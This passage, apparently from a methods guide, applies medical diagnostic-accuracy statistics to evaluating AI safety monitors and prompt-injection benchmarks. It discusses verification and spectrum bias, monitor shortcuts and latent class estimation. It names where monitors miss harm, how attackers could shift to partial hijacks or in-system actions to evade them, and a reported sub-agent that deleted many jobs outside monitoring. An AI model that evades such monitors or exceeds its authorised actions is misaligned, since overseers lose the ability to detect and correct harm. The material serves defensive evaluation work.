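When some runs are reviewed because users complained, the reviewed runs are not a random sample. Suppose a monitor catches 160 harmful runs and misses 40 among the 9,350 runs it doesn't flag, and users complain about 20 of the misses. Reviewers read those 20, then a random tenth of the remaining unflagged runs, where they find 2 more misses and 931 harmless runs. An analyst who treats all 953 as a random sample will estimate 216 misses (22/953 of 9,350) and a sensitivity of 43%. If the reviewers recorded why they opened each run, the analyst can count the 20 complaints once and multiply only the other 2 misses by ten, which gives the correct 40 misses and 80% sensitivity.

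Selection can also make the monitor look better than it is. Suppose the company kept full logs for only half of the unflagged runs, and that half contains 5 of the 40 misses. A sample of 935 runs with logs would contain one miss on average. Scaling that to all the unflagged runs gives 10 misses and a sensitivity of 94%, and the reviewed runs would give no sign that the other half had more misses.

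De Groot and colleagues point out that researchers can't test this assumption with the data they have, because the information that would reveal the problem is missing. In a prostate study they describe, 145 of 1,000 men met the criterion for an ultrasound and biopsy after a PSA test and rectal examination, but 54 of the 145 never had the biopsy, for unknown reasons. If those 54 were healthier or sicker than the other 91, no formula could recover that difference from the data on the 91.

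When the reasons for checking some cases and not others are recorded, de Groot and colleagues recommend multiple imputation. The analyst predicts each missing label from everything known about the case, fills it in several times to reflect the uncertainty, and combines the results. For a monitor, the useful information would include its score, the tools the agent used, and any complaint. However, keeping a random sample separate from the complaint-driven reviews is simpler and doesn't require a model of why people complain.

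### When unflagged runs get a weaker check

In the cases so far, each run got either the full review or none, which is called partial verification. Companies may instead check every run but use different methods for different runs, which is called differential verification. For example, a security engineer might investigate each flagged run using the mail server's logs, while an unflagged run gets a quick read or counts as harmless if nobody complains within a month. This problem is easy to overlook because every run in the table has a label.

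If the quick read catches only half of the harm, the reviewers in the example will find 2 misses instead of 4, and the weighted sensitivity will be 89% instead of 80%. If the quick read also mislabels harmless runs as harmful, it can make the estimate too low, as the false misses above did.

De Groot and colleagues give the example of a test for elbow fractures, in which doctors check whether the patient can straighten the arm. Patients who failed the test were supposed to get an X-ray. Those who passed got a phone call after 7 to 10 days, and came back for an X-ray only if their answers raised concern. But 181 patients who passed had an X-ray against the protocol, and De Groot and colleagues used these cases to estimate what X-rays of everyone would have shown. Among patients who passed, the estimated share without a fracture was lower than the original study had reported, and below the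 97% that doctors wanted before relying on the test.

The weaker check may also define the condition differently. Under a microscope, a pathologist can find a few inflamed cells in an appendix that would have healed without surgery. If doctors instead followed the patient for a few weeks, they would record the same case as no appendicitis, and de Groot and colleagues note that this may be the more useful answer. Similarly, waiting a month for complaints measures whether anyone noticed harm, which is closer to realized harm than to attempted harm.

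The amount of evidence a reviewer sees can matter as much as the reviewer's skill. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, had two LLM judges look for runs in which a benchmark's checker had rejected a valid result. The judges found 14 and 10 such runs with screenshots, but only 8 and 6 without them. Reviewers who had screenshots for flagged runs and only text for the rest would probably overlook many of the monitor's misses.

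De Groot and colleagues advise reporting accuracy separately for each reference standard. Evaluators of a monitor can also fully investigate a random subset of the unflagged runs, as happened by accident with the 181 extra X-rays.

### The ScopeBench audit

ScopeBench, in which agents can reach their goal only by breaking a client's limits, has a well-documented example of checking both kinds of verdict. Here the index test is the LLM judge that looked for violations in runs where the agent submitted no flag. There were 1,213 such runs, and the judge reported violations in 331. Caldwell and colleagues drew 50 runs from those 331 and 50 from the other 882. One expert labelled all 100 without seeing the judge's verdicts or which model had produced each run:

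| Judge's verdict | All runs | Sampled | Expert found a violation | Expert found none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 331 | 50 | 36 | 14 |
| No violation | 882 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

In the sample, the judge correctly cleared 50 of the 64 runs without a violation, a specificity of 78%. But half of the sample's verdicts were positive, compared with only 27% in the full set. If 14 in 50 positive verdicts are wrong, as in the sample, then about 93 of the full set's 331 are wrong. With 882 runs correctly cleared, the specificity is 882/975, or 90.5%, which Caldwell and colleagues used to correct their violation rates.

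The judge's sensitivity is 100% before and after weighting, because the expert found no violations that the judge had missed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the sample was small. If the judge had wrongly cleared 5.8% of the 882 runs, a random sample of 50 would still contain no misses about one time in twenty (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The judge would then have missed 51 violations and correctly reported about 238, a sensitivity of 82%. Even then, the benchmark would contain about 517 violations, fewer than the 558 on record, so in these figures the judge's false reports outnumber the violations it is likely to have missed.

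Caldwell and colleagues split the sample evenly so that it would include enough false positives, which made sense for a judge known to report too many violations. Someone more worried about misses would have the expert read more of the cleared runs. If the expert had read 80 cleared runs and found no misses, the lower limit on sensitivity would have been about 88%, but the estimate of specificity would have been rougher, with only 20 positive verdicts behind it. A second expert would also have helped, since Caldwell and colleagues acknowledge that a single grader may share a bias with the design of the tasks.

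### Rechecking only the disagreements

Discrepancy analysis, in which people recheck only the runs where the monitor and the reference disagree, also overlooks some of the monitor's misses. Suppose an LLM judge labels all 10,000 runs correctly except for 30 of the 40 harmful runs that the monitor missed, which it labels harmless. People who recheck every disagreement will find only the other 10 misses and estimate the monitor's sensitivity as 160/170, or 94%.

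Reading a random sample of the agreements corrects this. A tenth of the runs that both called harmless should contain about 3 of the 30 shared misses. Counting each of those as ten brings the total back to 40 and the sensitivity to 80%. The weights matter here too, because if the evaluator simply adds the 3 misses to the 10 already found, the sensitivity is still 92%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found several similar proposals in medicine, in which some patients with matching results also get the deciding test, but called for more research into whether they remove enough of the bias.

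Dong and colleagues used a version of this design to audit 150 runs that five benchmarks for computer-using agents had scored as failures. Their two LLM judges agreed on whether the failing score was right in 92.7% of runs, but they often disagreed about why the agent had failed. They disagreed on one or both questions in 74 runs. People reviewed all 74 and a random 30 of the 76 agreements, and the other 46 kept the judges' shared label. Under the final labels, 23 of the 150 failing scores (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of these, the checker had rejected a valid result, and in the other 7, the task was broken.

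Reviewing 30 of the agreements makes the audit much better than reading the disagreements alone, but there could still be errors among the 46 agreements left unreviewed. Even if people had confirmed all 30, an error rate of nearly 10% among the agreements would be hard to rule out, which would mean about 4 wrong labels in the remaining 46. If those were 4 more wrongly failed runs, the share would rise to 18%. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that they sampled only failing scores, so they can't say how often the benchmarks passed runs that should have failed.

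### What Anthropic's reviews can show

Anthropic and OpenAI both use "offline" monitors, models that read transcripts of the companies' own agents after the work is done. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, identifies no other company that has published information about such monitoring.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one Anthropic monitor checks 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. A further stage filters out likely false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining runs a week.

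Those weekly readings can show how many of the surviving alarms were real, but not how much harm the system misses, because a person sees a harmful run only if the monitor samples and flags it and the filter lets it through. A monitor that caught 90% of the harm it read would catch 22.5% of the harm in traffic sampled at 25%, and 0.18% in traffic sampled at 0.2%. All the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%, as ai.rud.is notes.

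One incident was discovered only because it caused damage. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, outside the monitoring, and a sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check. People complain when their jobs are deleted but might not notice a copied file, so incidents found through damage are a poor guide to what else happened.

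The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search of old transcripts that picked out 9.2 million for closer review and, in August, uncovered an incident from January. Even a careful review of those 9.2 million cannot show whether there was harm in the other 472 million. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. This leaves less traffic unmonitored, but measuring the monitor's misses would still require people to read some of what it cleared.

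Both companies estimate sensitivity by running their monitors on synthetic attacks, transcripts written to contain harmful actions, so that every positive is known in advance. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how many reach a human reviewer after the later filter. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything its employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence of sensitivity if employees notice only the obvious cases.

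The same problem affects the 17% miss rate for auto mode, the system that blocks dangerous actions by Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic measured this rate on 52 real actions that an employee had refused or that someone flagged afterwards. The set couldn't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and a monitor may also be most likely to miss those.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* labelled all 253 state-changing actions that the agent took on a set of deliberately ambiguous tasks, so its test of auto mode didn't rely on anyone having noticed the danger. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that should have been blocked, or 81%. Because the tasks were ambiguous by design, this isn't an estimate for ordinary work, and verification bias can't explain the whole gap between 17% and 81%. But the counts imply that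 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier that decides what to block, because auto mode lets some actions through without that check, including edits to files inside the project. A test of the classifier alone would leave those misses out.

A later comparison by Anthropic has a different weakness, because it covers only sessions that the company's safety pipeline had flagged. A model graded these sessions for harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved each action, and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the pipeline might flag the two kinds of session at different rates. If it flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto sessions, there would be 63 manual sessions and 72 auto sessions with known harm. Auto mode would then look safer among flagged sessions despite having more known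 harm overall.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers avoids the problem of checking only some runs. The researchers replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command, so they knew about every dangerous command they had planted, whether or not the tester refused it. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. This is good evidence that auto mode stops obvious dangers more often than inattentive human reviewers do, although the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose.

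### How many unflagged runs to read

The number of unflagged runs that reviewers need to read depends on how rare the misses are. In the running example, about one unflagged run in 234 is harmful, so reviewers would need to read about 5,850 runs to find 25 misses. That is well over half of all unflagged runs, and reading them would narrow the 95% range for sensitivity to roughly 76% to 84%.

Often the question is only whether the monitor is good enough. Suppose reviewers have confirmed 160 harmful runs among the alarms and find no misses in a random sample of the rest. The table gives the approximate sample they need before they can claim a minimum sensitivity with 95% confidence, for the 10,000 runs above and for a million runs with 950,000 unflagged:

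| Claim | Most misses allowed | Sample from 9,350 unflagged | Sample from 950,000 unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at least 50% | 160 | 170 | 17,500 |
| Sensitivity at least 80% | 40 | 660 | 67,000 |
| Sensitivity at least 90% | 17 | 1,430 | 146,000 |
| Sensitivity at least 95% | 8 | 2,650 | 269,000 |

If the number of confirmed cases stays at 160 but there are a hundred times as many runs, the sample has to be about a hundred times larger. The monitor also has to be better than claimed to pass. A monitor with a true sensitivity of exactly 80% would miss 40 cases, and a sample of 660 from the smaller pile would probably include two or three of them.

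Reviewers can estimate the number of misses more precisely, without reading more runs, by sampling high-scoring runs more heavily. Suppose the top-scoring tenth of the unflagged runs (935 runs) contains 30 of the 40 misses. If reviewers read 340 of these and 595 of the other 8,415, and weight each run by the inverse of its chance of review, their estimate will be about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 1,670. They should still sample some low-scoring runs, because a monitor may give its lowest scores to kinds of harm it doesn't recognize. Each miss found in that group would count as about 14, so a single one can still change the estimate substantially.

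A small random sample of unflagged runs is worth reading even when it can't support a strong claim. Reading fifty a week covers 2,600 in a year, and if none is harmful, the share of harmful runs among the unflagged is probably below about 0.12%. If the monitor were missing something common, reviewers would find harmful runs in the sample within weeks. But 0.12% of a million unflagged runs is more than 1,100 misses, which may be far too many when the harm is rare and serious. At that scale, evaluators have to add harmful runs of their own to get a useful estimate of sensitivity, and the estimate then depends on how closely those runs resemble real ones.

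## When test cases are easier than real ones

Harmful runs that evaluators write themselves tend to be blatant, and the harmless runs used for comparison are often routine. A monitor can separate the two almost perfectly and still do badly on the ambiguous runs that come up in use. Doctors similarly adopted some diagnostic tests with enthusiasm and later found them worthless. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) reviewed a series of studies in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* and attributed these failures partly to studying too narrow a range of patients, both with and without the disease. Researchers now call this distortion spectrum bias.

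Sensitivity and specificity are averages over easy and hard cases, so they change with the mix. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) reports on a dipstick test for urinary infection in 366 patients. The test's sensitivity was 92% among patients whose symptoms made infection likely, and 56% among the rest. If nine in ten of the infected patients in a study had such symptoms, overall sensitivity would be about 88%. If only three in ten did, it would be about 67%, even with the same dipstick and no laboratory errors.

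Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer to call this an effect rather than a bias because the variation between groups of patients is real. Both dipstick figures are right for the patients they came from, but it is a mistake to apply either one to a different mix of patients.

### The size of the effect in medicine

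The riskiest design recruits sick and healthy people separately, for example hospital patients with an advanced disease and healthy volunteers. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which raises sensitivity, and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy", which raises specificity. A benchmark that combines obvious attacks with routine office tasks has the same design.

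Lijmer and colleagues (1999) measured the effect across 218 evaluations of medical tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a sick person tests positive divided by the odds that a healthy person does. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a ratio of 4/0.25, or 16. Ratios were 3.0 times as high in studies that recruited sick and healthy people separately as in studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). Tripling the ratio from 16 to 48 would make the test appear to have about 87% sensitivity and specificity.

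In a later analysis of 487 studies, the estimated inflation was 4.9 times for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls. Only five studies had that design, so the confidence interval was wide, from 0.6 to 37.

The inflation doesn't always appear. *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases* covered 308 studies of tests for blood clots. Those with possible flaws in how they selected patients had slightly lower odds ratios than the rest, though the difference could easily be chance. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, leaving out the four studies with separate control groups barely changed the results. So evaluators have to look at which cases a monitor's test set contains, rather than try to correct its score by dividing the odds ratio by three.

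### Monitor A without the resisted attacks

In the invented set of 1,000 runs, 900 contain no attempted harm. Monitor A, which is good at spotting attacks, leaves 714 of those 900 unflagged, a specificity of 79%. Of its 186 false alarms, 108 fall on the 120 runs with resisted attacks. If evaluators leave out those 120 runs, A correctly clears 702 of the remaining 780, and its specificity rises to 90%.

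| Runs in the test set | A: sensitivity | A: specificity | B: sensitivity | B: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 74% | 79% | 90% | 90% |
| Without resisted attacks | 74% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Also without the agent's own errors | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The last row describes a test set of successful attacks and clean runs. Its labels are all correct, but it doesn't distinguish between the two monitors. Leaving out resisted attacks can raise specificity by much more than it does for A. Sinha's text monitor flagged nearly every resisted attack but only one clean run in 40, so its specificity would have risen from 32% to 98%.

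### Shortcuts in two sets of tool calls

A test set can include hard cases and still reward a monitor for the wrong skill. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) checked how well crude rules could predict the labels in published test sets. Two of these sets consist of individual tool calls, or steps, that Mou and colleagues labelled safe or unsafe. One comes from AgentDojo and the other from AgentHarm, a benchmark that includes harmful requests from users.

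Many of the results use F1, a score that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

A perfect monitor has an F1 score of 1. The formula doesn't include true negatives, so correctly leaving harmless steps unflagged doesn't directly raise the score, and F1 tends to rise when more of the cases are harmful.

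AgentDojo wraps each planted attack in a pair of tags containing the word "INFORMATION". These tags appear in the history of all 352 unsafe steps and 321 of the 868 safe ones. A rule that flags every step with the tags in its history, without examining the action, has a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 63% and an F1 of 0.687. The rule would have scored perfectly if the test set had left out those 321 safe steps.

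Another rule used only the tool's name, labelling each call safe or unsafe according to how most training calls to that tool were labelled. Its F1 was 0.901 when the training and test steps came from the same domains, such as banking and travel. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested it on a domain absent from the training data, its F1 fell to 0.495. Only 211 of the 1,220 steps used a tool that also appeared in another domain. The rule labelled all the others safe, including 209 that were unsafe. A monitor trained on AgentDojo could learn the same associations, and a test on familiar domains wouldn't reveal this.

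In the AgentHarm set, 525 of the 731 steps are unsafe. A rule that labels every step unsafe, without reading any of them, gets a respectable F1 of 0.836. If only 10% of the steps were unsafe, the same rule would score 0.18.

The mix also affects the score of a real monitor. TS-Guard, the guardrail that Mou and colleagues trained, has an F1 of 0.902 when every step counts equally. An interaction (all the recorded steps of one task) averages 7.29 steps if it is harmful and 1.65 if it is harmless, so harmful interactions dominate that figure. When each interaction counts equally, the F1 falls to 0.719.

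TS-Guard's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rises slightly from 0.754 to 0.776 under the second weighting. Its F1 score falls from 0.902 to 0.719, but the unsafe share of the total weight also falls, from 72% to 37%. That lowers the F1 score of a rule that calls everything unsafe from about 0.84 to 0.54, so TS-Guard looks better against this rule under the second weighting than under the first.

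### Changing one cue at a time

A cue can predict the labels without influencing a particular monitor. Demirkiran and Ernstberger first looked for such influence by comparing how often seven models, acting as monitors, blocked safe steps with and without the marker. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 239 of the 321 marked steps and 2 of the 547 unmarked ones. Claude Opus 4.8 blocked 12 of the marked steps and none of the unmarked ones. Haiku might have been reacting to the marker, but the marked steps also differ in other ways, most obviously in having an attack in their history.

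They therefore took 64 marked steps, half of them safe, and made edited copies of each. In one version they changed the tags to read "untrusted external content". In another they replaced the tool names with meaningless codes but kept the descriptions. In a third, the placebo, they changed only the spacing of the data. Haiku judged every version three times, because it can answer differently on identical input.

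Changing the tags lowered Haiku's blocking rate by 8.3 percentage points, and disguising the tool names raised it by 11.5. The placebo lowered it by 1.6. Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so only its false alarms changed. Its measured accuracy was 73% on the originals, 82% with the new tags and 62% with the disguised names. These differences are large enough to change Haiku's place in a ranking, although the proposed actions were the same.

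The effect doesn't seem to be general. Neither edit changed GPT-5.6 Luna's blocking rate by more than about one point, even though it too had blocked marked safe steps more often than unmarked ones. A compressed copy of TS-Guard changed its decision on 3 of the 64 steps when the tags changed.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger decline to call the benchmarks broken. A tag showing that text came from outside is relevant to safety, and a good monitor might reasonably use it. The new tags also made the text's origin clearer, and a meaningless tool name might justify some extra caution, so Haiku's changed judgments weren't necessarily mistakes. Nobody independently checked that the edits left the correct answer unchanged. The experiment shows that Haiku's score depends on how the benchmark presents a step, but not that the labels or the monitor are wrong.

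### Partial, delayed and resisted attacks

Test sets can also be too easy because their attacks are too thorough. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) presents 12,536 synthetic runs and labels several harder kinds of attack separately from full hijacks, in which every step after the injection serves the attacker. In a partial hijack, the agent obeys for one or two steps, then notices and returns to its task. In a delayed hijack, the agent keeps working on its task and takes a single harmful step later.

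The harmless runs include resisted attacks and "hard negatives", which are legitimate runs that look suspicious. In one hard negative, an email asks the reader to forward a document to an audit address that belongs to the user's own company. A filter that flags any run containing at least one of 26 suspicious words and phrases would flag 95% of the resisted attacks and 97% of the hard negatives, but only 71% of the successful attacks. It would flag just 24% of the ordinary harmless runs, so it would look moderately useful if the test left out the resisted attacks and hard negatives.

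Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, trained a small monitor on this dataset to read the whole sequence of steps. They compared it with a surface baseline, a simple classifier that uses features such as the number of steps, suspicious keywords and recipients outside the company. Both faced the same 1,722 test runs, whose task templates didn't appear in training:

| Kind of run | Runs | Flagged by surface baseline | Flagged by DriftNet |
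|---|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Partial hijack | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Delayed hijack | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Resisted attack | 218 | 17.0% | 0% |
| Hard negative | 204 | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary harmless run | 525 | 9.0% | 1.5% |

The baseline's overall sensitivity is 58%, which is not close to its sensitivity for any of the three kinds of attack. On a test set containing only full hijacks, its sensitivity would have been 90%, and evaluators would not have learned that it misses nearly nine in ten partial hijacks.

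DriftNet's results are much better, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform on real agents. One model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, generated every run. The names and companies in a run also often indicate which kind of run it is. Pinjari and Saint-Germain generated the different kinds of run in separate jobs, and in four of the five domains, jobs that started at the same time each created their own pool of fictional users, with names, companies and contacts. Most of these users therefore appeared in only one kind of run. A lookup table that matched these details to the training data, without using any information about what the agent did, classified 86.9% of the test runs correctly, compared with 55% for always guessing "not attacked". DriftNet reads the same text, so it may have learned some of these associations. Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge this and recommend repeating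 the test with the names removed.

The perfect result on resisted attacks probably has another cause. The instructions for generating those runs required the agent to explain its refusal, and the explanations average 54 words. DriftNet reads the agent's stated reasoning, so it may have learned to recognize a refusal. Zhang and colleagues found that real agents often ignore an injection without comment. Partial hijacks contain a similar clue, because the agent had to say what had gone wrong when it recovered. The dataset contains the right kinds of hard case, but its examples may be easier than real ones.

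### Mix and prevalence

Spectrum is the range of cases within the positives and within the negatives. It is easy to confuse with prevalence, which is only the share of cases that are positive, because both concern which cases are in the test.

Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, 10% of whom have such an infection. The first study compared infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and found 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. At 10% prevalence, a positive result would then mean a 78% chance of infection. A second study tested the general population and found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, which lowers that chance to 50%. A doctor who adjusted the first study's results only for prevalence would therefore be far too confident in a positive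 result.

Prevalence and the mix of negatives affect Monitor A's results differently. If clean runs and resisted attacks both double while the number of attempts stays at 100, prevalence falls from 10% to about 5%. A's specificity remains 79%, but the share of its alarms that are correct drops from 28% to 17%. If prevalence instead stays at 10% and resisted attacks grow from 120 to 450 of the 900 negatives, A's specificity falls from 79% to 50%.

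In practice, prevalence and the mix of cases often change together. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a study of 23 meta-analyses that found sensitivity or specificity varied with prevalence in about one in three. A wave of attacks on an AI agent would probably bring more successful hijacks and more attempts that the agent resisted, so prevalence would rise and the negatives would become harder to classify.

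### Matching the test to real use

One remedy used in medicine is consecutive sampling, in which researchers include every eligible patient who arrives during a set period, so they can't pick convenient cases. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study that tested ultrasound for leg clots on consecutive patients and found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Studies that chose their patients in other ways had reported a sensitivity of 100% and specificities of 92% to 100%, perhaps because they left out ambiguous scans or patients who were hard to examine.

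Evaluators of a monitor could likewise take every run from one week, including the confusing ones. That would give a realistic specificity, but the sample might contain only a handful of harmful runs. To estimate sensitivity, they would have to add harmful runs from elsewhere, and the design would again resemble the one Lijmer and colleagues warned about.

Evaluators should report results separately for each kind of run, whatever its source. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend separate false-alarm rates for ordinary runs, resisted attacks and hard negatives, because monitors fail on them for different reasons. Small subgroups give imprecise estimates. For example, DriftNet's 93.2% on delayed hijacks comes from 117 runs, so its 95% confidence interval is about 87% to 96%.

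Hard negatives should match the harmful runs in length, tone, tools and everything else except the harm. Human reviewers should also check the hard negatives' labels. When the model that wrote the *AgentDrift* runs reviewed them, it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, mainly because they looked suspicious. Evaluators who trusted the model's verdicts would have relabelled harmless runs as attacks and given higher scores to monitors that made the same mistake.

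Adding many hard negatives can make a test harder than real use, so the overall specificity needs reweighting. Evaluators multiply the specificity for each kind of harmless case by that kind's share of the harmless cases in deployment and add the results. Haiku's specificity was 25.5% on safe steps with an injection marker and 99.6% on the others. Marked steps made up 37% of the safe steps in the AgentDojo set, so its overall specificity there was 72%. If injections precede only 2% of safe steps in a company's own traffic, Haiku's expected specificity is 0.02 × 25.5% + 0.98 × 99.6%, or about 98%. The mix hardly affects Opus 4.8's overall specificity because it did well on both kinds.

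Reweighting requires an estimate of the mix of cases in deployment, which evaluators can get by reading a random sample of ordinary runs. It also assumes that the test cases of each kind resemble the real ones, so it can't fix resisted attacks that are too easy to recognize. And it can give a few cases a large effect on the estimate. The TS-Guard copy changed 3 of its 64 decisions (4.7%) when the tags changed. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger reweighted this result to match all 673 marked steps in the AgentDojo set, the estimate nearly doubled to 9.1%.

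### When an attacker chooses the mix

Attackers can adapt to what they learn about a monitor, whereas diseases don't change their symptoms in response to a test's published weaknesses. If a company used the surface baseline and attackers discovered that it rarely detects partial hijacks, they could switch to those, and its sensitivity would fall from 58% to about 11%. Last month's mix of attacks would therefore be a poor basis for weighting next month's. For deliberate attacks, the lowest sensitivity among the subgroups is a safer guide than any average. It is 11% for the baseline and 93% for DriftNet. A weighted average is still reasonable for the agent's own mistakes, since nobody is selecting them to get past the monitor.

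Attackers can also make the harmless cases harder. Suppose someone filled a company's inbox with injections that the agent resists. They would gain nothing from the agent, but a monitor like Haiku might block about three in four of the harmless steps that followed. If half of all harmless steps came after an injection, Haiku's expected specificity would be 63%.

Even the lowest subgroup score covers only the kinds of attack that evaluators thought to include. Pinjari and Saint-Germain didn't test DriftNet against attackers who knew how it worked. In 11 of the 12 attacks it missed, the agent's harmful actions, such as freezing a card or moving an email, stayed inside the user's own systems and involved no outside address. Most of those runs also lacked a readable injection, so the misses may partly reflect faulty test cases. But an attacker trying to evade the monitor would probably start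 with actions that stay inside the user's systems.

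## Estimating accuracy without a trusted label

The corrections so far need either a reference with known error rates or some runs that have been labelled correctly. When evaluators have neither, only several imperfect tests that often disagree, they can use a statistical method called latent class analysis. It treats the true status of each run as unobserved, or latent, and estimates each test's accuracy from how often each combination of verdicts occurs. Tests with unrelated errors should rarely flag the same harmless run, so when they agree on an alarm, the condition is probably present.

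### From patterns of verdicts to accuracy

Suppose three monitors read 10,000 unlabeled runs of the email assistant. All three flag the same 1,466 runs, exactly two flag 702, exactly one flags 1,998, and none flags the other 5,834. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume these counts split evenly among the monitors.

The method assumes that every run belongs to one of two hidden classes, positive or negative. Write π for the prevalence of the positive class, and Se and Sp for each monitor's sensitivity and specificity. The chance that monitors 1 and 2 flag a run and monitor 3 doesn't is then:

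π × Se₁ × Se₂ × (1 − Se₃) + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × Sp₃

The first half covers positive runs that produce this pattern, and the second half covers negative ones. Multiplying the rates together is right only if the monitors' errors are conditionally independent.

An algorithm called expectation-maximization finds the values that best explain the counts. The evaluator starts with a guess, such as a prevalence of 30% and a sensitivity and specificity of 80% for every monitor. The expectation step uses the guess to calculate the chance that each run is positive. For a run with three alarms, this is (0.3 × 0.8³) / (0.3 × 0.8³ + 0.7 × 0.2³), or 96.5%. The other patterns work the same way:

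| Alarms | Runs | Chance of being positive | Expected positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,466 | 96.5% | 1,414 |
| 2 | 702 | 63.2% | 443 |
| 1 | 1,998 | 9.7% | 193 |
| 0 | 5,834 | 0.7% | 39 |

The maximization step treats these expected positives as actual counts. They add up to about 2,090, so the new prevalence is 20.9%. Monitor 1 flagged all of the 1,414, two thirds of the 443 and one third of the 193, which is 1,774 of the 2,090, a sensitivity of 84.9%. It flagged 2,600 runs in total, so its other 826 alarms were among the 7,910 expected negatives, which gives a specificity of 89.6%.

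The evaluator then repeats both steps with the new values. The second round gives a prevalence of 21.0%, a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.4%, and later rounds settle at 20%, 90% and 90%. Dawid and Skene used this algorithm in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) to estimate how often observers make mistakes in patient records, and called it "slow but sure".

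The same counts have a mirror-image solution, in which 80% of runs are positive and each monitor has a sensitivity and specificity of 10%. Evaluators rule it out by assuming that each monitor does better than guessing, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%. Some AI judges only narrowly meet this assumption. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applied a latent class model to repeated ratings from single language models. The smallest model it tested accepted 78.6% of bad answers on one benchmark, and its sensitivity and specificity added up to only 109%.

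### Counting what the data can determine

Evaluators can't estimate more unknowns than they have independent observations. Two tests sort runs into four groups, but the four shares add up to 100%, so only three are independent. There are five unknowns: the prevalence, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test.

| Design | Observed quantities | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 |
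| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Two tests, two populations, same accuracy in both | 6 | 6 |
| Four tests, one population | 15 | 9 |

With two tests in one population, very different estimates of prevalence and accuracy can fit the results equally well. If only monitors 1 and 2 had read the 10,000 runs, both would have flagged 1,700, each would have flagged 900 that the other didn't, and neither would have flagged 6,500. These counts fit a prevalence of 20% with 90% sensitivity and specificity for both monitors, but they also fit a prevalence of about 40% with about 65% sensitivity and 100% specificity. Collecting more runs wouldn't show which is right.

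*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to estimate accuracy with only two tests and no trusted label. The method applies both tests to two populations with different prevalences and assumes that each test is equally accurate in both populations. The second population then adds three observed quantities but only one unknown, its prevalence.

Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The estimated prevalences were 2.7% and 71.7%, and the tests missed an estimated 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. These estimates are close to the 3.0% and 3.3% that the tests missed among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been proven by culture. But Hui and Walter say that independence is reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Both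 of these tests rely on a reaction in the skin of the arm, so they might well be wrong about some of the same people. The culture results can't be used to detect false alarms that the two tests share, because all 362 patients had the disease.

Assuming equal accuracy across deployments is risky for monitors. Suppose two monitors watch the assistant at two companies, where 10% and 40% of runs are harmful. Both monitors catch 90% of harmful runs at each company, but their specificity is 90% at the first and 80% at the second, where the assistant resists more attacks. Hui and Walter's method would estimate a sensitivity of 78%, a specificity of 92%, and prevalences of 14% and 57%. The sensitivity estimate is 12 points too low even though the true sensitivity was the same at both companies, and the estimates would still fit the counts perfectly.

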